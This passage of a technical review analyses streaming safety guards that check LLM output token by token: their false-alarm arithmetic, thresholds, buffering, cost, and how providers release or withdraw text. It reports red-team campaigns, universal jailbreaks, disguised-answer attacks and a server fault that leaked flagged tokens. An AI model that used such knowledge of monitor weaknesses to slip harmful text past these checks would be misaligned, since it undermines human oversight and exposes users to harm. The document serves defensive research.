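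Two earlier attempts show how easily a guard can learn the wrong distinction from its training data. In one, the developers relabelled about 19,000 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. False alarms halved, but the share of harmful responses the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it now treated whole topics as safe. In the other, one model wrote the safe responses and another wrote the unsafe ones. The guard's accuracy on pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The developers suspect that it had partly learned to tell the two models apart.

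Training on the corrective data alone made the guard worse on the benchmarks. The developers then averaged its weights with those of the first version, which raised the average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6 and reduced false alarms by 38%. But averaging also undid some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, the corrected guard detected 72.6% of harm that began partway through a response before averaging and 47.6% after, while its benchmark F1 rose from 76.3 to 81.0. The guard without averaging might therefore be the better choice for a service that streams its text, despite its lower F1.

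### A second opinion after a flag

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checks every token with a fast guard. When the guard flags a token, a slower checker writes a summary of how the response will probably continue, reasons about whether the whole response would be harmful, and gives a verdict. The system stops the response only if the checker also judges it harmful. In the paper's example, a fast guard may block an answer about preventing overdoses at the last word of a phrase like "how to overdose".

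The checker is the same small model as the guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, with additional weights. To train it, the researchers cut responses at random points and had GPT-4o write the predicted continuation and the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each prediction with the actual continuation, and the researchers discarded the poor ones.

They also retrained the fast guard to resist disguised requests. These are the results with GPT-4o as the guarded model, averaged over four attacks and four collections of harmless requests:

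| | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Retrained guard, no checker | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| Original guard with checker | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| Full system | 12.5% | 7.2% |

Nearly all of the reduction in refusals comes from the checker, which lets through very few additional attacks. It can only cancel flags, so it cannot catch harm that the fast guard misses. With DeepSeek-R1 as the guarded model, refusals fell from 19.4% to 9.4% and attack success fell from 8.6% to 6.4%.

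Wang and colleagues explain the benefit of retraining by what the guard learns from the reasoning data, but their formula doesn't support this. Let $g_s$ be the gradient from ordinary token labels and $g_r$ the gradient from the reasoning data. They keep only the part of $g_r$ that lies along $g_s$, which gives the update

$$g = g_s + \lambda\, \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s$$

(leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Both terms are multiples of $g_s$, so the reasoning data can lengthen, shorten or reverse a training step, but it can't add a direction of its own. The improvement may come from further training on token labels for disguised requests. Comparing the system with a guard trained on $g_s$ alone would show whether it does.

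The checker may also expose the reader to more text, because the guarded model keeps writing while the checker reasons for up to 1,024 tokens. If the verdict takes two seconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second, another 100 tokens may reach the reader after a correct flag. Wang and colleagues report low attack success and little extra running time, but neither figure includes this exposure. A service could avoid it by holding back text after the first flag until the checker finishes.

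### Checking whole sentences

SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, waits for the end of a sentence before judging the text. The service holds each sentence back until the guard approves it, while the model writes the next one, so the reader stays about one sentence behind the model. In their test responses, a sentence-sized piece averaged about 10 tokens, which take 0.2 seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second.

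The guard is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained it first on complete conversations, then on a mixture of complete and partial ones. They cut off most of the partial unsafe responses near the first sentence that showed the harm. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark with many disguised requests, the second stage raised the share of unsafe responses that the guard flagged within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

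| Benchmark | SentGuard, flagged within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, flagged within two sentences | SentGuard, false alarms | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Averaged across the test sets, including StreamSafe, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and raised false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones. Its large advantage on WildGuardTest is unlikely to come from simply flagging more responses of every kind, because its false alarm rate there is low.

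Two of SentGuard's results on BeaverTails seem inconsistent. It flagged 93.2% of unsafe responses within six sentences. Given its false-alarm rate and the benchmark's mix of safe and unsafe responses, that would mean an F1 of about 94. But its F1 on finished responses was only 81.2. Either it flags many unsafe responses partway through and approves them once they are complete, or the two tests treat its third label, "uncertain", differently.

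This test measures detection time from the start of the response, so a flag in the second sentence counts as a success even if the harm begins in the fifth. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard needed less than 5% of the response on average, or roughly 22 tokens. Some of its decisions may therefore be predictions based on the request, although its developers describe it as reacting to evidence in the text.

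### Comparing the guards

Three of the guards for streamed text have been scored on the same six response benchmarks, and four have been tested on XSTest's 446 responses, 368 of which are safe.

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 on six benchmarks | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8B | 80.4 | 3.8–4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 8B | 81.9 | 4.5% |
| SentGuard | 4B | – | 4.6% |
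| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8B | 83.6 | 5.4% |

The false-alarm rates correspond to between 14 and 20 responses, so they don't show a clear difference between the guards. Qwen3Guard-Stream has a range because two research groups tested it and got different results.

HaloGuard has the highest average score despite being by far the smallest model, but two benchmarks account for its lead. It scored 96.4 on HarmBench and 81.7 on SafeRLHF, where StreamGuard scored 83.3 and 69.2. StreamGuard did better on the other four. HaloGuard was weakest on WildGuardTest, where it missed 30.1% of the harmful responses. Its developers used its errors on these benchmarks to design corrective training data. They excluded copies and near-copies of the test responses, but the data still targeted the kinds of mistakes HaloGuard had made on the benchmarks. StreamGuard had a similar advantage on three of the six benchmarks,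 because its training data included their official training sets.

Tests with the same benchmark name can also differ. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen had an F1 of 70.5 on SafeRLHF in the comparison with HaloGuard but 93.2 on Safe-RLHF in the comparison with SentGuard, so the two groups must have used different responses or labels. FreoStream's refusal rates can't go in the table because they come from other collections and GPT-5 judged the final responses.

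Results on timing are even harder to compare, because each group measured something different:

| Guard | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Average share of a harmful response written before the stop | 18% |
| StreamGuard | Flagged by the end of the first harmful sentence | 92.6% |
| SentGuard | Flagged within the first two sentences | 90.5% |
| HaloGuard 2.0, earlier version | Detected harm that began partway through | 47.6% |

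HaloGuard's figure, which looks worse than the others, comes from the only test here in which every harmful response began harmlessly. The choice of test can greatly affect a guard's result. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B was on time for 89.9% of the responses in StreamGuard's test, but in SentGuard's it flagged an average of only 70% within two sentences. That gap of about 20 points is far larger than the 2.7 points between Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and StreamGuard.

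## Thresholds and the cost of checking every token

A guard that checks every token of a response runs hundreds of times, and each check could stop the response by mistake. A service that uses such a guard therefore has to choose a threshold, how many flags should stop a response, and which text to send to a classifier that uses more compute.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a guard wrongly flags harmless text with probability $p$ at each check. If the $n$ checks of a response are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

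$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which is also the formula for the success rate of repeated prefill attempts. With $p$ at 0.1% and 500 checks, the guard would stop 39% of harmless responses. To get that down to 1%, it could make only one error in about 50,000 checks. Checking less often also helps. A guard that checks once every ten tokens, about the length of a sentence in the test responses of Yu and colleagues, would stop 4.9% at the same error rate.

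Real checks are far from independent. The prefix at token 201 contains the prefix at token 200, so a guard that misclassifies one will usually misclassify the other. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that if we know nothing about the dependence, the rate for whole responses can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$ (or 1, if $np$ exceeds 1). In the example, that range is 0.1% to 50%. The rate is lowest when all the false flags fall in the same few responses, and highest when no response gets more than one.

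A service therefore can't predict how many users it will interrupt from the error rate per token alone. It has to run the guard on complete harmless responses and count how many the guard stops. If the guard stops 2% of them, the 500 correlated checks stop as many harmless responses as about 20 independent checks would.

### Requiring more than one flag

A service can ignore isolated errors by stopping a response only after two consecutive flags. If the checks were independent, this would reduce false stops in the example from 39% to 0.05%.

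Correlation between errors removes most of that benefit. Suppose the error rate per token is still 0.1%, but after one false flag the guard also flags the next token half the time. Stopping at a single flag then interrupts about 22% of harmless responses, and waiting for two in a row interrupts about 12%.

The Streaming Content Monitor, the guard that Li and colleagues trained on word labels, instead stops a response at the $k$th flagged token, wherever the earlier flags were:

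$$\sum_{j \le t} \mathbf{1}[c_j \ge \theta] \ge k$$

where $c_j$ is the harm score of token $j$ and $\theta$ is the threshold. As they increased $k$, precision (the share of stopped responses that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. For every 100 harmful responses, the guard went from missing 1 and wrongly stopping about 19 harmless ones to missing 9 and wrongly stopping about 2. Li and colleagues suggest a small $k$ for filtering children's content and a larger one for customer service.

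These precision figures would be much lower on ordinary traffic, where far fewer responses are harmful than the roughly 44% in the dataset. With that mix, a precision of 0.98 means the guard stops roughly 1.5% of harmless responses. At the same rate, if only one response in 1,000 were harmful, about 94% of the responses the guard stopped would be harmless.

The count also never resets, so the guard is more likely to stop long responses by mistake. If it wrongly flags each harmless token with an independent probability of 0.1%, and $k$ is 3, it would stop 1.4% of harmless responses of 500 tokens, but 88% of those of 5,000 tokens. Counting only recent flags would avoid this. A larger $k$ also lets the reader see more flagged text. If $k$ is 10 and the system releases each token immediately, nine flagged tokens reach the reader before the guard stops the response at the tenth.

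### Setting the threshold on whole responses

There is a simple way to handle correlated checks, which is to set the threshold using the highest score in each response. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with a set of $n$ harmless responses. If $M_i$ is the highest harm score that the guard gives at any point in response $i$, they choose the lowest threshold $\theta$ for which

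$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : M_i > \theta\}}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable share of harmless responses stopped. With 999 responses and a budget of 1%, at most nine may raise an alarm. Whatever the correlation between checks, $M_i$ already reflects it. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and only if future traffic resembles the calibration responses.

Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold with a method that fits a separate statistical model for each step and accumulates the evidence in a sequential test. The single threshold was competitive and raised its alarms earlier. On Li and colleagues' data, scored by a 1.5B version of their monitor, it caught nearly all the harmful responses. On conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model, scored by Meta's Llama Guard, it caught fewer than 80%, because a well-chosen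 threshold can't make up for a weak classifier.

When the false-alarm rate is fixed this way, requiring several flags may help very little. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested this on responses that fall into endless repetition, which is a different failure from harmful text but also has a clear starting point. They allowed false alarms on 1% of normal responses and reset the threshold for each stopping rule. With a single flag, the median delay between the start of the repetition and the first alarm was 124, 88 and 41 tokens for three classifiers. With four consecutive flags, it was 124, 110 and 33 tokens. Waiting for four flags delays the alarm, but it also allows a lower threshold, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

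Tight budgets also require a lot of calibration data. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, a service needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless responses, with the threshold at the highest score among them. Gao gives the figure of 59 responses for a 5% budget. For a budget of 0.05%, the formula gives about 6,000.

Gao also shows that a threshold may not transfer to new cases, even when the classifier ranks cases well. The classifiers tested predicted whether an AI agent would follow an instruction planted in its input. One had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. For two others, thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao considers 38 cases too few for firm conclusions about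 detection.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check responses token by token on a commercial service, with a false-alarm rate far below those of the guards described so far. They cover a narrow subject, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the first generation. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which a language model used to write training examples.

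One classifier read the request and another read the response. At every token, the response classifier predicted whether the complete response would be harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that training worked better when the prediction was the highest score so far,

$$\max_{j \le t} \sigma(z_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the raw score at token $j$ and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. This matches how a service uses the classifier, since a later low score can't undo a stop.

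Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Their goal was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. A bug bounty for the first-generation classifiers did find one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

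One report during the prototype test looked like a success but depended on a software fault. The classifier correctly flagged the harmful text, but the server could still send up to 128 more tokens. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault.

### Reading the response together with the request

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could spread a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the request. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The large difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

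*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It processes the request first, then checks the response in small batches of tokens together with the request. A disguised answer is much easier to recognise next to the request that set up the disguise.

An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The old system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attack queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, because a larger model had to read every response.

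### A cheap first stage

A separate guard model that rereads the whole prefix after every token processes about 125,000 tokens for a 500-token response. If it stores its earlier computations, as Anthropic's classifiers do, it processes each token only once, but the service still has to run a second model.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade. A small classifier reads everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. (FreoStream's slow checker has a similar role.) If the small classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the large one costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of traffic reaches the large one, the average cost is

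$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the first cascade, the small model cost about a third as much as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore cost 43% as much as running the large model on everything, and the small model accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

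The small classifier must miss few attacks, so Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known ones. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage, because each one uses extra computation instead of interrupting an answer.

### Probes, averaging and an uneven loss

Since the small model accounted for most of the cost, the next step was to replace it with a linear probe. The probe multiplies the numbers in the main model's internal activity by learned weights and adds them up:

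$$z_t = w^\top u_t + b$$

Here $u_t$ is the activity at token $t$, taken from all the model's layers. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

Gao points out that a probe reads the model's internal activity, which the model computes from the text, so an ideal reader of the same text could do at least as well. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two made different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

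To prevent single tokens from triggering a false alarm, the researchers average the scores over the last $m = 16$ tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} z_{t-i}$$

Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The high score alone corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9%, while the average of all sixteen, −3.25, corresponds to about 4%. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the scores jump from −4 to 4 when harm begins, the average becomes positive only at the ninth harmful token, which takes less than a fifth of a second at 50 tokens a second. The deployed system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. This has the same purpose, and the server stores only one number.

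The other change concerns the training labels. Each exchange has a single label, $y$, for the whole text, and giving that label equal weight at every position would teach the probe to forecast. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by its own score:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\ell$ penalises a wrong prediction and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are.

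If a harmful response has averaged scores of −4, −4, 3 and 4 at four positions, the first two together get 0.05% of the weight. Training hardly changes those two scores, so a harmless beginning can keep its low score. If a harmless response has scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight, so training strongly corrects that false alarm. Because the weights always add up to 1, training still raises the highest scores in a harmful response whose scores are all low.

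Averaging and weighting each made the probe more accurate, and it was most accurate with both. The probe's training loss makes it respond more to harm already in the text, whereas StreamGuard is designed to forecast what will follow. Focusing on existing harm should reduce false alarms on sensitive but innocent openings, but it may also make the probe trigger later.

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores:

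$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If we ignore the probe's compute, the formula gives 5.5% of the large classifier's compute, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 43%. This agrees with the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues measured.

### Refusals, cost and 1,700 hours of attacks

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
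|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the separate classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

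The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on January 1, 2026. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the first generation, it refused only 0.073% of queries, and 0.05% is only about a third lower than that. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes refusals of harmful queries, so the share of harmless queries refused may be lower.

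A refusal rate of one in 2,000 queries will bother few people in a chat window, but an agent may send a thousand queries to finish one job. If all the refused queries were harmless and the errors were independent, the agent would have a 39% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once during the job.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder than its predecessors. At the rate attackers found vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

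Participants in the bounty program for the earlier cascade of two models didn't find a universal jailbreak either. Experts outside the program then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty program that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none exists. All these results concern weapons-related questions, so they don't show how well the method would work for subjects with less clear boundaries.

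As in the tests of Any-Depth Alignment, the researchers counted a recorded attack as stopped if it was flagged at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. This is the most important limitation for partial outputs, and the researchers acknowledge that it may lead them to underestimate the attacks' success rate.

### PGuard: scoring inside the main model

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Alibaba researchers, takes a similar approach to a much wider range of harms. It reads the main model's activity at three layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. It covers 29 categories of risk, including weapons, insults and unqualified medical advice, each with its own threshold.

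The simplest version of PGuard scores each token separately. The other two also keep a running summary of the text so far, which makes their scores steadier. About 93% of the responses flagged by a guard with running averages had at least 50 consecutive high-scoring tokens, compared with 60% to 69% for the simplest version. A service could therefore require a run of flags from the steadier guard and lose few of its detections. But this steadiness also makes consecutive scores highly correlated, so a run of flags is weaker evidence than it seems.

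Even a tiny classifier can slow a model down if the server has to wait for its scores. Lin and colleagues therefore update the running summary at every token but compute a score only at intervals, such as every ten tokens. The server transfers the scores while the main model keeps generating text. With PGuard, a model with 122 billion parameters generated 0.82% to 2.26% fewer tokens per second.

On eight collections of responses, the best version for a 9-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 86.0, compared with 83.0 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, which must run as a separate model. The method performs less well on harmless traffic. The versions for small models flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the same collection, but those classifiers were meant to detect a far narrower range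 of content.

PGuard can also work as the first stage of a cascade. Lin and colleagues passed the text it flagged to YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard that generates reasoning before its verdict. On Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses, and the full cascade blocked 0.056%.

| | Constitutional Classifiers++ | PGuard with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Weapons-related harm | 29 categories of risk |
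| Escalated | 5.5% of real traffic | 0.215% of Alpaca responses |
| Blocked in the end | 0.05% | 0.056% |
| Added cost | About 1% | 0.82–2.26%, before review |
| Human attackers | 1,736 hours | Not tested |

The two block rates are close by coincidence, since Alpaca contains almost nothing sensitive. Lin and colleagues report 99.8% fewer calls to the reviewer, but the reduction would be smaller on ordinary traffic, which contains more sensitive text.

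In a test with jailbreak prompts, the reviewer raised precision on responses from 95% to 100%, but recall stayed at 86.4%. The percentages fit a test with only 22 harmful responses, three of which PGuard missed and the reviewer therefore never saw. Lin and colleagues used fixed collections of attacks, and they acknowledge that these don't show how well PGuard would work against people who adapt to it. A service also has to train a new PGuard for each main model, even for models in the same family.

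## Releasing, holding back and withdrawing text in deployed services

A guard that flags a response at token 75 protects the reader only if the service hasn't yet sent the harmful text. A service can send every token immediately and run the guard in parallel, release text in chunks after the guard has checked each one, or hold the whole response until it passes. It can also choose among these designs for each request.

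### Checking before or after release

In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) treats each release as an irreversible decision. A guard that runs after release can find a forbidden passage at the earliest possible moment and still be too late, because the service has already sent the chunk that completed the passage.

Frost's own guard blocks a response once it contains both halves of a forbidden pair of text patterns. It checks each new chunk together with the text so far, and the server sends the chunk only if no pair is complete. In one example, the pair is the whole words "color" and "shape". A chunk ends in "color", but the next begins with "s", so the word becomes "colors" and no longer matches. Later the response contains "color" as a whole word, and then a chunk arrives that ends in "shape". The guard withholds that chunk, although the next one might have turned the word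 into "shapes".

In 101,653 test cases, this guard made the same decisions as a program that reread the whole response at every step, which is good evidence that it enforces its patterns at the right moment. Frost acknowledges that this isn't evidence that the patterns cover much harm. A paraphrase would get past them.

Guards that judge meaning can run fast enough to work in parallel with the model. *Predict, Don't React* reports that seven sizes of StreamGuard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The Llama-3-8B model they guarded took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so on average each decision arrived before the next token. These guards ran on hardware as fast as the model's. A guard that takes 100 milliseconds, perhaps because the service has to call it over a network, falls five tokens behind a model writing 50 tokens a second.

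The larger delay usually comes from waiting for enough text. A guard may need 15 or 100 tokens of a harmful passage before it can detect the harm, and faster computation doesn't reduce that number.

### How long a buffer has to be

With a hold-back buffer, the server always keeps the latest $b$ tokens. If the harm starts at token $a$ and the model has reached token $g$ when the guard triggers, the reader has the text up to token $g-b$. The exposure is therefore

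$$E = \max(0,\; g - b - a)$$

If the model generates $v$ tokens a second, a buffer of $b$ tokens delays the text by $b/v$ seconds. The total time hardly changes, because the server can release the remaining text once the complete response passes its last check.

Suppose the guard needs to read $k$ harmful tokens and then takes $d$ seconds to decide. The trigger comes at $g = a + k + vd$, which gives

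$$E = \max(0,\; k + vd - b)$$

The buffer removes all exposure if $b$ is at least $k + vd$, wherever in the response the harm starts. The shortest such buffer delays the text by $k/v + d$ seconds.

With $k$ at 15, $d$ at 0.1 and 50 tokens a second, the service needs a buffer of 20 tokens and the reader waits 0.4 seconds. If the guard needs 130 harmful tokens, the buffer grows to 135 tokens and the wait to 2.7 seconds. Faster models shorten the wait. At 200 tokens a second, the 15-token case needs a buffer of 35 tokens, but the reader waits less than 0.2 seconds.

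Because $k$ varies between responses, a buffer sized for the average will be too short for many of them. A developer could instead choose a length that covers, say, 95% of the harmful responses the guard detects in testing, although no buffer helps with harm that the guard never detects.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) measures exposure in video in much the same way, by counting the harmful frames a viewer sees before the guard acts. It pairs this count with the probability that the guard interrupts a harmless stream.

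The table compares the designs for a model writing 50 tokens a second. The harmful text starts at token 60. The guard detects it at token 75 and takes 0.1 seconds to decide, so the stop takes effect at token 80. The waiting times are for a harmless response of 400 tokens.

| Design | Harmful tokens released | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once, check in parallel | 20 | None |
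| Hold back the latest 20 tokens | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Release in checked chunks of 40 tokens | 0 | 0.9 s |
| Hold everything until checked | 0 | 8.1 s |
| Decide per request | 0 if held, otherwise 20 | 8.1 s if held, otherwise none |

Checking in chunks works well here partly by luck. If the harm started at token 70 instead, the guard couldn't recognise it before token 85. The chunk ending at token 80 would pass its check, and the service would release ten harmful tokens. The 20-token buffer would still expose none, because it always holds back the newest text, while a service that works in chunks may have just released everything it had. Such a service could prevent this by holding each approved chunk until the next one has passed, but the text would take longer to appear.

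Checking text in chunks adds little delay if the model keeps writing during each check. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay for SentGuard by replaying responses that averaged 16 sentences, with a guard that took 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to a response. Checking each sentence while the model wrote the next added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote faster than the guard could check, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures measure the delay in finishing the response. The reader also has to wait for the model to complete the first sentence, and guards can take longer than average when a server is busy.

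### The choice providers offer

Several large providers check text before release by default and offer developers a faster mode with weaker protection. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both modes for OpenAI models hosted on Azure. In the default mode, the service collects text in a buffer, runs its filters and returns the approved text in chunks. With the asynchronous filter, it sends every token immediately and checks the text in the background. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of any violation.

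That is roughly 170 words, or four to five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second. In Microsoft's sample exchange, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the words begin to arrive, and the message that then stops the stream covers almost 1,000 characters. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster, asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools. It also strongly recommends that developers who choose the asynchronous filter act on the late signals, for example by redacting text already on the screen.

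Late detection can also have legal consequences. Microsoft warns that text flagged as protected material after release may not qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against copyright claims.

Amazon's cloud service has the same two modes, and the buffered one is again the default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that chunks sent in the asynchronous mode may contain inappropriate content until the scan is complete. This mode also can't mask sensitive information. Masking replaces something like a phone number with a placeholder, which is of little use once the number has been sent.

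By default, OpenAI's toolkit for adding checks to an application waits for all checks to finish before sending a response. If a developer turns on streaming, the toolkit checks the request first but sends the response while the output checks are running. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". The text stays on the screen until a program removes it, so how long it appears depends on the application.

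Developers may abandon safe defaults because they notice the delay. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the AI SDK developers' toolkit, addresses complaints that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks. One of the user-suggested fixes it lists is switching to the asynchronous filter.

Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* gives developers two ways to divide the text. They can send every $N$ characters as a separate segment, or use a sliding window, where the guard checks the latest $N$ characters each time $X$ new ones arrive. Suppose $N$ is 200 and $X$ is 50. With separate segments, a harmful passage of 100 characters has about an even chance of being split between two checks. With the window, every passage of up to 150 characters appears whole in at least one check, but the guard reads each character four times.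 (Separate segments needn't be judged in isolation, since developers using Alibaba's fast service must send an identifier that links the checks of one exchange.)

Alibaba Cloud describes the check as coming before the text reaches the user, but it also tells developers to revoke or replace harmful text that is already on display. A service that checks text in a sliding window before release still needs a plan to withdraw it, because a later check may show that text approved earlier was the start of something harmful.

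### Holding text back for some users

Most requests are harmless, so a service can avoid delaying nearly everyone by holding back only the responses it has reason to suspect. If it holds 1% of responses for 20 seconds each, the delay averages 0.2 seconds across all responses, but only a few people experience it.

In its guidance for developers, OpenAI lists delayed streaming as an early, mild measure against a user who may be violating its policies. The service runs additional checks before it sends any text, and starts streaming only if the response passes. For clearer violations, OpenAI blocks the user from its models. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users so that these measures affect only that user instead of the whole application.

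An OpenAI help page from June 2026 describes a similar check for requests about cybersecurity and biology. The user sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, then either the response or the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says an account that has recently sent many risky requests may face these checks on every request for a while, whatever the topic. Users can retry with a faster, less capable model without these checks.

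This design depends on getting the first decision right. If a disguised request from a new account looks ordinary, the service streams the response at once and can rely only on its parallel checks. But a security researcher with a long record of legitimate but alarming questions has to wait every time.

When OpenAI was preparing to release its Astra model, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. The checks may also interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, or an agent that has been running for a long time. If Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

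### When a classifier stops Claude partway

Anthropic's classifiers can end a response after part of it has reached the developer's application. As Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explained in November 2026, the stream then closes with "refusal" as the stated reason for stopping. The server reports this as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. Any attempt to continue leads to more refusals until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused the first one, or clears the conversation.

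Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output after a refusal. Anthropic recommends saving partial text after a lost connection, so an application that handles both cases the same way could keep text that a classifier had stopped.

Developers can also turn on fallback, which passes a refused request to another Claude model. What happens to the partial text then depends on whether the application was streaming:

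| Request | Text written before the classifier stopped it |
|---|---|
| Streaming, no fallback | The application has it and should discard it |
| Streaming, with fallback | It remains valid, and the next model continues from it |
| Not streaming, with fallback | The server omits it, and the next model answers without seeing it |

Anthropic tells developers who stream with fallback that "nothing you have already received is invalidated". A marker in the response shows where the second model took over from the first. On the next turn, developers are supposed to send back the text from before the marker but leave out the first model's reasoning and any unfinished tool calls.

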